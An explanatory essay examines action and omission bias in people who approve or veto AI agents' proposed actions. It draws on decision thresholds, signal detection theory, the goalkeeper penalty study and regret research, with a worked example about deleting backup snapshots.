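# Action bias in people who decide whether AI agents may act

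## What action bias means when the choice is whether to let an AI agent act

Action bias is a preference for acting over doing nothing when the expected results don't justify acting. The expected results of a choice are the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. In a mild case, a driver leaves a slow motorway queue for a side road because moving feels better than sitting still, even though the navigation app shows the same arrival time either way and the detour burns more fuel.

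Economists and psychologists have studied action bias for decades, and doctors have their own name for it. AI systems now run commands, send messages and spend money on people's behalf, and many ask a person for permission first. If people lean towards action, they might say yes too readily. It is hard to establish whether they do, partly because researchers have seldom tested action bias in this setting, and partly because "action" can mean two different things when a person makes the decision and a machine carries it out.

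### Action bias and its opposite

*Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, an early paper on the subject by Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), observes that people have a penchant for action and often have good reasons for it. The bias appears when they favor action even where those reasons no longer apply. People who act often are therefore not necessarily biased. A plumber who always shuts off the water at the first sign of a leak, for example, is right to do so. Acting shows bias only when waiting could have been expected to turn out at least as well, given what the person could have known at the time.

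In medicine, action bias is also called commission bias, and it means treating or testing when waiting would be as good or better. A table of reasoning errors from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) lists it as "Commission (action) bias" and gives the example of a doctor who prescribes two antibiotics, against local guidance, in the belief that more is better. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, an article on how to teach prescribing, describes a subtler case. A trainee doctor treats a patient for a kidney infection instead of a simpler urinary tract infection, to avoid missing something serious, and gives too little weight to the harm that antibiotics do. This feels like caution to the trainee. The choice is between more treatment and less, as it usually is in practice, rather than between treatment and no treatment.

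Some medical writers describe the bias by its motive. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making*, a review for surgeons, says that the impulse to intervene is sometimes right, and that the problem is operations that surgeons choose mainly to relieve uncertainty or satisfy expectations. Such a motive is a useful warning sign but a poor definition of the bias, since an anxious surgeon may still pick the best option. The definition by expected results avoids this problem, but it requires someone to work out what the results of waiting would have been.

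Omission bias, the opposite of action bias, is the tendency to prefer not acting, or to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of errors in emergency medicine, gives the example of a physician unsure whether to give a clot-dissolving drug to a stroke patient with mild symptoms. A physician with omission bias gives more weight to the bleeding the drug might cause than to the damage the untreated stroke might do.

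The term covers both how people choose for themselves and how they judge other people's choices. *The omission strategy*, a paper in moral psychology, argues that people avoid harmful acts because they expect others to condemn acts more harshly than failures to act. It illustrates this kind of judgement by comparing a person who poisons a victim with one who withholds the antidote. Isolating the bias requires keeping everything else equal. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) did this in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, using scenarios that held intentions, motives and consequences constant and varied only whether the harm came from an act or an omission. Choosing and judging both matter when someone approves an AI system's actions at work, because a manager may later review that person's choice.

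### Agents, supervisors, requests and plans

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking steps itself, such as opening an airline's website, picking a seat and paying for it. A chatbot that writes a packing list is not acting as an agent. The supervisor is the person who can approve, refuse, edit or stop what the agent does. This could be a parent deciding on their phone whether a shopping assistant may place the weekly grocery order.

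An approval request is a prompt asking the supervisor to allow one action before it happens, such as "Send this email to 40 customers?" A plan is a sequence of steps that an agent proposes before it starts. For a weekend trip, the plan might be to compare trains, buy the cheapest ticket, reserve a hotel near the station and put both bookings in the calendar. A supervisor who approves a plan allows several actions at once, including some whose details nobody knows yet, such as which hotel will have a room.

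Suppose an engineer at a small company sees that last night's backup failed and asks an agent to fix it. The agent finds that the backup disk is full and proposes deleting old snapshots, which are copies of the company's data from earlier dates, to make room for tonight's backup.

If the engineer says yes, the backup will probably succeed, and the snapshots will be permanently deleted. One of them may hold the only copy of a contract that a colleague erased in the spring. If the engineer waits until morning to find out what the snapshots contain, the risk is one missed backup, which does harm only if the main system also breaks down before the next successful one. The engineer could also take a middle course and tell the agent to delete only the two oldest snapshots, or to move all the snapshots to another disk.

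Approving the deletion may be the right choice here. If the company keeps second copies of every snapshot elsewhere, deleting the snapshots is the sensible repair, and an engineer who delays for a week leaves the company without a fresh backup for that long. The case is useful because deleting looks like progress on the task and waiting looks like letting the fault continue, regardless of which choice has the better expected results.

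### Consent and veto

Engineers were working out how people and computers should share decisions long before there were AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten levels of automation. It runs from the person making all the decisions to the computer doing the job if it decides the job should be done, and also deciding whether to tell the person anything.

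Levels five and six, in the middle of the scale, matter most for agents. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, the computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. The computer does the same work at both levels, but the person has to speak up to start the action at level five and to prevent it at level six.

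Aviation has the same distinction under other names. *Automation management strategies*, a study of airline pilots, calls the first "management-by-consent", in which the automatic system cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under "management-by-exception", the system can start actions on its own, and the pilot steps in when something looks wrong. Writers on AI tend to call these a human in the loop and a human on the loop. IT Revolution, a publisher of books on technology management, recommends a human in the loop for high-risk tasks and a human on the loop for lower-risk ones, where the AI decides and people can override it.

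In a consent arrangement, the agent acts only if the supervisor approves, while in a veto arrangement it acts unless the supervisor stops it. One product can use both. A coding agent might read files while the user watches, but ask permission before deleting anything. Or the user might approve a five-step plan, then let the agent carry out each step unless they intervene.

If the supervisor doesn't respond, the agent takes no action under consent but goes ahead under veto. Suppose the engineer has gone to lunch. Under consent, the agent waits and the snapshots survive, but if the engineer stays away for the rest of the day, tonight's backup fails again. Under veto, the agent announces the deletion, allows perhaps ten minutes for an objection and then deletes the snapshots.

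Silence is also hard to interpret afterwards. The log looks the same whether an engineer read the notice and decided to let the deletion run or never saw the notice. Silence can be evidence of bias only if the engineer made a choice. A written approval shows that someone pressed a button, but not that they read the request.

### Two meanings of "action"

In everyday choices, the person who decides to act usually carries out the act, and that act changes things. For example, a driver turns the wheel and the car leaves the motorway. When a supervisor decides whether an AI agent may act, "acting" can mean either that the supervisor does something or that the agent's action goes ahead and changes the world. The table sets out the possible responses to the proposed deletion.

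| Arrangement | Engineer's response | Does the engineer do something? | Does the world change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Clicks "approve" | Yes | Yes, the snapshots go |
| Consent | Clicks "refuse" | Yes | No |
| Consent | Stays silent | No | No |
| Veto | Stops the agent | Yes | No |
| Veto | Stays silent | No | Yes, the snapshots go |

Under consent, the snapshots are deleted only if the engineer acts, so the two meanings of action bias overlap a good deal. Under veto, the two meanings refer to opposite choices, because the snapshots are deleted unless the engineer steps in.

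A supervisor who leans towards changing the world wants to see the problem dealt with. They are therefore more likely to allow the deletion in both arrangements, by clicking to approve it under consent or by not intervening under veto. If refusing would have been better, the result is a wrongful approval, which means allowing, by a click or by silence, an action that the supervisor should have refused.

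By contrast, a bias towards doing something oneself leads to needless interventions under veto, because the supervisor can only act by interfering. They may stop, edit or override a system that would have done as well or better if left alone. Suppose the agent has confirmed that every snapshot has a second copy and has begun deleting. The engineer, feeling useless as the list shrinks, halts it halfway, and the backup fails for another night. Under consent, the supervisor can act by approving, refusing or editing, so we can predict from this bias that the engineer will respond to the prompt, but not how. The bias might show up mostly as needless edits, such as rewriting a command that was already fine.

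The claim that action bias makes people approve too much is therefore incomplete. The bias predicts more approvals under one meaning of "action", but fewer under the other when people have a veto.

Omission bias, too, can favor either blocking or allowing the agent's action. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a paper reporting laboratory experiments on generosity, defines a commission as implementing an outcome by taking an action and an omission as allowing an outcome by being inactive. On that definition, an engineer who silently lets the deletion run under veto has lost the snapshots by omission, even though the agent actively deleted them. Someone who minds harm less when they only allowed it could therefore let a deletion run under veto that they would never have approved under consent. This is an inference from the definitions, not a measured result. It also leaves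 open how approving feels, since the engineer who clicks "approve" deletes nothing by hand and may experience the click as an act or as little more than getting out of the agent's way.

### Other reasons for saying yes

Suppose the engineer approved the deletion. The approval may have been correct, given what the engineer knew. If it was not, action bias is one of several possible explanations, and the others have little to do with action itself.

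Automation bias is accepting what a machine proposes with too little checking. The engineer says yes because the agent has been right all week and its explanation of the full disk reads well. Changing the proposal would distinguish this from action bias. If the agent had recommended leaving the snapshots alone and missing tonight's backup, an engineer with automation bias would have accepted that just as easily, while one with action bias, in the sense of wanting the world changed, would have pushed for a fix.

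Approval fatigue is declining scrutiny as approval requests pile up. An engineer who opens the list of snapshots and reads the dates at nine in the morning may approve the fortieth request of the afternoon without opening the list. Action bias should be present from the first request. Tiredness also doesn't always lead to approval. *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance*, a paper on why few Dutch people choose a higher deductible, names decision fatigue as a possible factor behind omission bias, which would lead tired people to do nothing. A tired supervisor's response probably depends largely on which option takes the least effort. That is silence under veto, but it may well be approval under consent if refusing means having to explain what the agent should do instead.

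People also tend to follow defaults. A default is whatever takes effect, or is already selected on the screen, when a person makes no deliberate choice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, described a broader tendency to stick with the status quo, meaning to do nothing or to keep to one's current or previous decision. An engineer who allowed a similar deletion last month, and allows this one because that is how the company handles full disks, is therefore sticking with the status quo by approving. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron later pointed out that the idea combines two claims: that people like the present state of affairs, and that they are reluctant to take the step that would change it, which is omission bias. On an approval screen, the default might be a highlighted "Allow" button that responds to the Enter key, or a box marked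 "always allow" that the engineer ticked weeks ago. Moving the highlight to "Refuse" would change the answers of people who follow the default, but it would not change a real preference for acting.

These causes can also work together. An engineer who is tired, trusts the agent, wants the backup fixed and finds the cursor already on "Allow" has four reasons to press Enter, but the log will record only the approval. We therefore can't tell from a high approval rate alone how much each cause contributed. Isolating action bias requires a comparison, such as a mirror test, which presents the same choice twice with acting and not acting swapped.

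## When a preference for acting is a mistake

SciTechDaily's *Action Bias* (2022), a popular introduction to the subject, lists three reasons Patt and Zeckhauser suggested for people's preference for acting. Quick action probably helped our ancestors survive, other people reward those who visibly do something, and acting teaches us what works.

A preference for acting is a bias where these reasons don't hold, and they hold only partly for the proposal to delete the backup snapshots. An engineer who approves it will find out whether tonight's backup succeeds, but not what was in the deleted snapshots. The manager may praise the repair in the morning, but nobody praises an engineer for keeping a contract that nobody knew was at risk. The engineer is also deciding for the company, and according to SciTechDaily's account of Patt and Zeckhauser's results, people lean towards action more strongly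 when they decide for others, and then favor the actions likely to earn them the most credit.

When people know nothing else about a choice, they seem to assume that acting is better. In *Are Actions Better Than Inactions*, Sunderrajan (2022) found that participants rated actions more favorably than inactions in three experiments and chose actions more often in a fourth. Sunderrajan attributes this partly to a belief that actions have better outcomes. That belief may be a reasonable first guess, but a supervisor usually knows more, such as which files the agent proposes to delete and whether copies exist. To judge whether that information justifies acting, we need to estimate the value of each option.

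### The approval threshold

Suppose an agent's proposed action is either harmless or harmful. Approving it brings a benefit B if it is harmless and a loss L if it is harmful, both measured against refusing, which counts as zero. If the probability of harm is p, approving is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is more than zero when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which rearranges to:

p < B/(B + L)

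In the snapshot example, suppose a successful backup tonight is worth 1 and losing an irreplaceable file is a loss of 100. The threshold for the chance of harm is then 1/101, or about 1%. If approving and refusing are the only options, the engineer should refuse a deletion that has a 98% chance of doing no harm, even if that feels overcautious. Approving 100 such deletions would, on average, gain 98 and lose 200.

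Doctors have had a version of this calculation since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it as a rule that doctors should treat a patient once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%. The formula looks different from our supervisor's because it uses the chance that the treatment is needed rather than the chance that the action does harm.

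Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that the original model's thresholds often differ implausibly from those doctors use. One possible reason is that patients and doctors don't weigh benefits and harms equally, so the revised model includes a term for how much a particular person minds the harm. Supervisors can differ in the same way. An engineer who rates the harm of losing a file at 20 rather than 100 has a threshold of almost 5%, and may approve a deletion with a 3% risk without any bias towards acting. A colleague who thinks this reckless may just disagree about how bad it would be to lose the file.

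### Waiting to check

The engineer can also open the snapshots before deciding. The loss from checking is k, which covers the engineer's time and any harm from the delay. We assume for now that the check always reveals whether the deletion is harmful. The engineer then approves a harmless deletion and refuses a harmful one, so checking is worth (1 − p)B − k.

Checking is better than approving at once when the expected loss it prevents, pL, is greater than the value lost by checking, k, which means p is above k/L. Checking is better than refusing outright when p is below 1 − k/B. If k is 0.2, the engineer should approve without checking when the chance of harm is below 0.2%, check when it is between 0.2% and 80%, and refuse without checking when it is above 80%. The table gives the expected value of each option at four levels of risk.

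| Chance of harm | Approve now | Check first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.4% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5% | −4.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | −89.90 | −0.10 | 0 |

At a 0.4% risk, approving is better than refusing, but checking is better than both, so an engineer who approves straight away is making a mistake. Between 0.2% and 1%, a bias towards acting would do harm by making people skip the check. At a 0.1% risk, opening every snapshot wastes the engineer's time.

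The result depends heavily on k. If opening the snapshots takes so long that tonight's backup can't run, checking loses the whole benefit it was meant to protect, and the engineer might as well refuse. With these values of B and L, checking is never the best option once k exceeds about 0.99.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, set out the same three-way choice for doctors. The doctor withholds treatment when the disease is unlikely enough, treats without further tests when it is likely enough, and tests only in between. Under this approach, according to a text from the National Academies Press, a test is useful only if its result could change the decision. In the text's example, a patient's probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. If the doctor would treat at 76% anyway, the test is no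 use for that decision. Similarly, an engineer who will delete the snapshots whatever they contain has no reason to open them.

Real checks miss some problems, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how the two testing thresholds shift with the accuracy of the test. If the engineer's check catches only 90% of harmful deletions and never raises a false alarm, the lower threshold barely moves, from 0.2% to 0.22%, but the upper threshold falls from 80% to about 7%. Above that, the engineer should refuse even if the check would often find nothing wrong, because the harmful deletions it missed would do too much damage.

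Designers can apply the same reasoning to the software itself. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a Microsoft system that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked the user or prepared an appointment. An approval request is the middle option. It also interrupts the user, and an agent that asks about everything leaves the user with less attention for the few requests that need checking.

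### Skill and suspicion

A supervisor can approve a harmful action because they can't tell that it is harmful, or because they need a lot of suspicion before they refuse anything. Signal detection theory, a set of methods that psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, measures these separately. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a reviewer refuses and F the share of harmless requests that the same reviewer refuses. Sensitivity, or how well the reviewer tells the two kinds apart, is:

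d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, or how much suspicion the reviewer needs before refusing, is:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often has a sensitivity of zero. The criterion is positive when a reviewer leans towards approving and negative when they lean towards refusing.

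Take two invented reviewers, Dana and Luis, who each see 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Dana | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests (out of 100) | 80 | 35 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (out of 900) | 45 | 90 |
| Approval rate | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 2.49 | 0.90 |
| Criterion, c | 0.40 | 0.83 |

Luis and Dana have identical approval rates, but Luis approves 65 harmful requests and Dana approves 20. Luis is worse at recognizing harm and also needs more suspicion before refusing. A manager who saw only the approval rates would miss both differences, and calculating them requires knowing which requests were harmful. Experimenters can know this by writing the requests themselves, but an ordinary approval log seldom records it.

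A bias towards letting agents act should raise the criterion without making the reviewer worse at recognizing harm. However, a high criterion doesn't prove bias, because the best criterion depends on the stakes and on how common harmful requests are. This example assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless requests and one for harmful ones, that checking isn't possible, and that B is 1 and L is 100 as before. In a workplace where 10% of requests are harmful, the best criterion for someone with Dana's sensitivity is about −0.97. With that criterion, Dana would refuse 99% of the harmful requests but also 39% of the harmless ones. In a workplace where only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the best criterion is about 1.85. With an actual criterion of 0.40, Dana is much too lenient for the first workplace and too suspicious for the second.

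### The mirror test

These calculations require estimates of p, B and L, which people can dispute. A mirror test, which presents one choice in two swapped versions, avoids most of these disputes. The test relies on the assumption that how an outcome comes about should not affect how people choose. *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) starts from the same assumption, which comes from classical economics.

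In one version of the backup case, the agent asks permission to delete the snapshots. In the mirror version, the backup software will delete them automatically tonight, and the agent asks permission to cancel the deletion. The stakes are the same, so an engineer who would rather have the backup should approve the first request and refuse the second, while one who would rather keep the snapshots should do the reverse. An engineer who approves both requests favors acting regardless of the outcome, and one who refuses both favors not acting.

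Someone who sees both versions may notice the trick and try to answer consistently, so researchers can give each version to a different group. If everyone decides based only on the outcome, the two approval rates should add up to 100%, apart from chance differences between the groups. Suppose 70% of one group approve the deletion and 50% of the other approve the cancellation. The extra 20 percentage points mean that the share of people who would approve whichever request they saw is 20 points larger than the share who would refuse whichever they saw.

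Patt and Zeckhauser used a related approach in surveys about environmental decisions. Respondents could help one of two sites, and the wording arbitrarily presented helping one as an improvement and helping the other as preventing a decline. They preferred to make an improvement. Some also chose to create a gain that caused a loss elsewhere, which Patt and Zeckhauser call strong action bias. The decisions were hypothetical, so respondents faced no consequences for choosing badly.

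A mirror test of agent approvals would need careful wording. If the backup software has already scheduled the deletion, an engineer might assume that somebody checked the snapshots, so the deletion would seem less risky and the two requests would no longer be equivalent. The engineer might also approve both requests because of automation bias, since the agent proposes something each time. To rule that out, the agent could list the two options without recommending either.

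The test also can't detect every kind of action bias. Someone who overvalues a working backup because they want to see the problem dealt with will give up the snapshots in both versions, and so look consistent. Finding that mistake would require going back to the threshold and asking what the backup is actually worth.

### What goalkeepers do

The best-known study of action bias in real decisions is about penalty kicks in soccer. The ball starts 11 meters from the goal and arrives in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the center before seeing clearly where it is going. Bar-Eli and colleagues searched television archives for penalties from top leagues and championships and had three judges record the direction of each kick and each dive. They left out the kicks that missed the goal and a few that the judges disagreed about, which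 left 286.

The keepers stayed in the center for 18 of these kicks (6.3%) and saved six of them (33.3%). They saved 14.2% when they dived to their left and 12.6% when they dived to their right. Bar-Eli and colleagues conclude that the keepers should have stayed put, given where the kickers were aiming, and that they dived because of action bias. They suggest that a goal feels worse to a keeper who stood still because diving is the norm. In a survey of 32 leading Israeli goalkeepers, 25 regarded diving as more normal than staying.

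The goalkeepers were experienced professionals with a great deal of money at stake, so the result is more striking than one from a questionnaire about imaginary choices. But the 33.3% comes from only 18 kicks. At the save rate for dives, we would expect two or three saves from those kicks, so the advantage of staying in the center is three or four extra saves. Bar-Eli and colleagues calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Even so, a 95% confidence interval for the save rate when staying in the center runs from about 16% to 56%, and the lower end is close to the rate for dives.

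The keepers who stayed may also have had a clue about where the ball was going. Of the 18 kicks they faced, ten went to the center, compared with 29% of all kicks. We can correct for this by multiplying the share of all kicks that went in each direction by how often keepers saved them there. This gives a save rate of about 17% for a keeper who always stays in the center, compared with 12% for always diving left and 11% for always diving right. Staying is still best, but by much less than in the original figures. The keepers who stayed saved six of the ten central kicks, and if they had saved only four, staying would have been no better than diving left.

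Another objection is that if keepers started standing still, kickers would aim for the corners, and standing still would stop working. Bar-Eli and colleagues say this too, and limit their claim to how kickers aimed at the time. Jarrett (2007), in *Don't jump! Advice for goalkeepers from economic psychology*, made the same point by suggesting that readers send the study to goalkeepers and keep it from strikers.

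Game theorists handle this with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player varies their choices so that the other can't gain by changing theirs. Azar and Bar-Eli (2010), in *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?*, calculated it for the same 286 penalties. In equilibrium, keepers would stay in the center 11.0% of the time instead of 6.3%, and kickers would aim there 20.3% of the time instead of 28.7%. A keeper would then save about 12% of kicks whichever option they chose. Keepers therefore stay in the center less often than the theory predicts, but the equilibrium rate is still far lower than the 33.3% save rate might suggest.

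Azar and Bar-Eli also compared the equilibrium with other ways of predicting play, such as choosing at random or matching the keepers' dives to where the kicks usually go. Across all nine combinations of kick and dive, the equilibrium prediction differed from the actual numbers by a total of 75, and the next best prediction by 116. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because that study took the kickers' behavior as fixed, but Azar and Bar-Eli suggest that the action bias may be small.

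Other equilibrium studies provide little evidence about the center. Bar-Eli and colleagues note that Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) found play consistent with equilibrium, but keepers in that sample stayed in the center only about 2% of the time, so the result is based almost entirely on choices between left and right. Sentana Lledo (2015), in *The Behaviour of Players in Games with a Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, found that professional penalties fitted the theory when the analysis included only left and right, but not when it included more options.

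Keepers may also have been wrong about where penalties go. Azar and Bar-Eli asked 21 of Israel's best goalkeepers to mark ten kicks by a top player on a picture of the goal, and to divide up 100 kicks from a season by where they went. On average, they put only about 10% in the center. If that were true, staying would save about 6% of kicks and diving about 13%, so a keeper who believed it would have good reason to dive. These weren't the keepers in the 286 penalties, and kicks in their league may have followed a different pattern. But if keepers elsewhere held similar beliefs, better statistics might change what they do, whereas a keeper who hates standing still would probably keep diving.

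## How regret and expectations push people towards acting or waiting

Bar-Eli's team explained the goalkeepers' dives by regret, arguing that a goal feels worse to a keeper who stood still. This contrasts with the best-known finding about regret, which is that in most experiments people expect a bad result to hurt more when someone caused it by acting than when someone left things alone. Which pattern applies depends largely on what people consider normal in the situation.

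### The action effect

People associate more regret with a bad result of acting than with the same result of not acting, which researchers call the action effect. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced it in 1982 with a story about two investors. Paul owns shares in company A, thinks about switching to company B and decides against it. George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Both learn that they would have been $1,200 better off with company B. Feldman's *What is normal?*, a paper on the causes of regret, reports that 92% of 138 people thought George would feel greater regret.

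Paul and George end up with the same shares and the same loss, so the difference in regret must come from how they got there. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that George can easily imagine having left his shares alone, whereas Paul has to imagine doing something he didn't do.

Kahneman and Dale Miller developed this into a broader account, norm theory, in 1986. People react to an event by comparing it with the alternatives that come to mind, and normal alternatives come to mind most easily. When an unusual choice ends badly, people can easily imagine having made the usual one, so they feel more regret. On this account, George regrets switching shares more than Paul regrets keeping his because investors normally keep their shares. If investors normally switched, Paul should feel worse.

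Another of their stories shows that the person who feels more regret may not be the one who gets more blame. Mr. Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers, and Mr. Smith often does. Each gives a hitchhiker a ride and is robbed by him. Of 138 people, 88% expected Jones to feel more regret, but 77% thought others would criticize Smith more. An engineer who approves deletions every week might feel little regret about a bad one and still get a good deal of blame.

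*The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) repeated three classic experiments comparing routine and unusual behavior, with 684 participants and a preregistered analysis plan. The results supported the original claim that people expect more regret after unusual behavior.

The size of the action effect also depends on what "acting" means. George changed an earlier choice, but acting can also mean starting something new. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, compared the two using stories about money, education, jobs and parties during the Covid pandemic. When acting meant changing an earlier choice, their Iranian participants expected to regret acting more than not acting, by 0.58 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average.) When acting meant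 starting something new, the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. These figures come from groups of 37 and 43 people, and the contrast between changing and starting appeared for jobs and education but not for money or health.

### Regret after an earlier loss

*The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) pointed out that most regret experiments presented decisions in isolation. Real decisions usually follow an earlier result, and if that result was bad, people may see a change as the normal response.

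Their first experiment gave 165 students a story about two soccer coaches, Steenland and Straathof. In one version, both coaches have lost a match 4–0. Steenland fields three new players for the next match, Straathof keeps the same team, and both lose again, 3–0. In another version, both coaches won the earlier match 4–0, and in a third, the students learned nothing about that match. Each student said which coach would feel more regret. The second and fourth experiments asked the same question. The table shows how many students chose Straathof, who kept the same team.

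| Earlier match | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 5 of 55 | 1 of 25 | 6 of 50 | 9% |
| No information | 14 of 55 | 6 of 25 | 9 of 50 | 22% |
| Lost | 37 of 55 | 21 of 25 | 32 of 50 | 69% |

After an earlier loss, most students expected more regret from the coach who did nothing. Zeelenberg and colleagues call this the inaction effect.

To find out why, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 75 students rated each coach's responsibility and regret from 1 to 7. After an earlier loss, students rated Straathof 5.2 for responsibility and 4.8 for regret, and Steenland 3.2 and 2.9. Once the analysis took responsibility into account, the earlier result no longer helped to predict regret. This suggests that people regret bad results when they feel responsible for them, and that after a loss they feel more responsible for doing nothing.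 But responsibility may not explain everything, because students who knew nothing about the earlier match held the coaches equally responsible (4.0 each) and still rated Steenland's regret somewhat higher (4.9 against 4.0).

The third experiment tested whether any earlier loss would lead people to expect more regret from inaction. In this story, two amateur coaches lose heavily, either to a professional team or to other amateurs, and then lose again to an amateur team. When the first loss was to amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected more regret from the coach who kept the same team than from the one who changed it. When it was to professionals, only 27 of 50 did. Losing to professionals gives an amateur coach little reason to change the team, and the students seem to have taken this into account.

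Changing course after a failure can be the right decision, because failures often provide useful information. Acting because of an earlier failure is action bias when that failure is irrelevant to the current choice. For example, if last week's backup failed because of a power cut, that is no reason to delete snapshots tonight, but an engineer who did nothing last week may still feel a need to act now.

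The fourth experiment, with 150 students, compared regret with disappointment. When the decision followed an earlier loss, 32 of 50 students thought the coach who kept the same team would feel more regret, but 37 of 50 thought the coach who changed it would feel more disappointment. Most also thought the coach who made changes had higher hopes of winning. Some earlier studies asked only who would feel worse, which can mix up these two emotions.

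The students in these experiments guessed how fictional coaches would feel after losing a match, with both coaches described side by side. Zeelenberg and colleagues accept that imagined regret may differ from real regret, but argue that it still matters because people consider the regret they anticipate when they choose.

Itzkin, Van Dijk and Azar (2016), in *At Least I Tried*, gave 330 Israelis six stories about failed decisions, including the investors and the coaches. Three stories contained a reason to change course, such as an earlier failure or new circumstances. Participants expected less regret after acting in those stories. However, the stories also differed in other ways, and everyone read them in the same order, so the reason to change may not explain the whole difference. People who focus on achieving gains also expected less regret after a failed action than people who focus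 on avoiding losses. Two supervisors with the same instructions and recent history might therefore differ in how inclined they are to act.

### Habits, expectations and social norms

"Normal" can refer to what a person usually does, what the situation or the person's role calls for, or what other people generally do and approve of. Feldman ran four experiments to test whether each of these separately affects regret.

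In the first experiment, 231 students in Hong Kong imagined a society that valued either action or inaction, then read the story of the two coaches as if it took place there. In the second, 300 Americans read a version of the investor story with $1,000,000 at stake. The investors had a habit of either acting or holding back, and worked for a company whose unofficial motto was either "go for it!" or "if it isn't broken, don't fix it!", though a third of participants read nothing about the company's norms. The third experiment combined the coaches' habits with the result of their last match, and the fourth varied all three kinds of normality at once.

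Participants rated who would feel more regret on a scale from 1 (definitely the person who did not act) to 6 (definitely the person who acted). Across the experiments, switching social norms from inaction to action moved answers towards the person who did not act by 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for habits and 0.59 for expectations. These estimates are too close to say which of the three matters most. In the fourth experiment, habits had the largest effect, although Feldman had predicted that they would have the smallest.

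The effects were roughly additive. When all three favored action, the average answer was 2.08, well toward more regret for not acting. Norms had little effect on how much joy participants expected after a good result, so they seem to matter mainly when things go wrong.

The effects may be smaller in real workplaces. Feldman's stories stated the norms outright, and participants in the third experiment were even told that an earlier loss put pressure on the coaches to change the team. Employees usually have to work out such expectations from hints, which can conflict. For example, a company may tell engineers to be careful with deletions while praising whoever closes the most tickets.

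### Does the action effect hold up?

No one seems to have finished a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) of the action effect yet. Chambers (2022), in *Charting meta-analytic evidence for the action-effect*, announced that a plan for one by Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman had passed peer review. Yeung and Feldman later asked other researchers for data in a notice from the European Association of Social Psychology, *Meta-analysis on action-effect (action vs. inaction emotions/counterfactuals asymmetries)*.

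The closest completed work is *Decision avoidance and post decision regret*, which combined 59 effects from 13 papers on ways of avoiding a decision, such as postponing it or handing it to someone else. On average, avoiding a decision was associated with slightly less regret (0.23 standard deviations), but this difference could be due to chance. Keeping the status quo was the only form of avoidance that reliably reduced regret. This fits the Iranian results, in which the action effect was clearest when acting meant changing an earlier choice.

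Regret may also change over time. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in 1994 that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. Yeung and Feldman repeated the work in 2022 with mixed results, according to FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a database of replications. Three of the studies they repeated supported the pattern, with weaker effects than the original, and one did not. According to Silicon Canals, a news site, the study that did not support it asked people about regrets from their own lives.

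Zeelenberg and colleagues also mention two surveys in which people regretted their recent actions and failures to act about equally. They suggest this is because people know the reasons for their own choices, whereas characters in short stories often act for no stated reason. The action effect is therefore well established for judgements about fictional people, but much less certain for people's regret about their own decisions.

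### From regret to choices

Expecting to regret something doesn't necessarily change what a person does. Feldman and Wong tested choices directly, in four experiments on whether people would stick with a plan after bad news about it. The wording presented either continuing or pulling back as the action. People were more inclined to continue when continuing was presented as the action, by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). This comes close to testing the same choice with the action label swapped, and it suggests that after a failure, people lean towards whichever option looks like action, even if that means putting more into a failing project.

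Itzkin and colleagues describe a study by Azar in which people made business strategy decisions after an earlier result that did not help predict future ones. People were no more likely to change a strategy that had failed than one that had succeeded. Earlier failures may therefore affect expected regret more reliably than they affect decisions.

### Harm, blame and the appeal of acting

A preregistered meta-analysis combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The bias was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in decisions. There were some signs of publication bias (studies with clear effects are more likely to be published), but the overall effect remained after most corrections for it. There were too few samples to establish when the bias is strongest.

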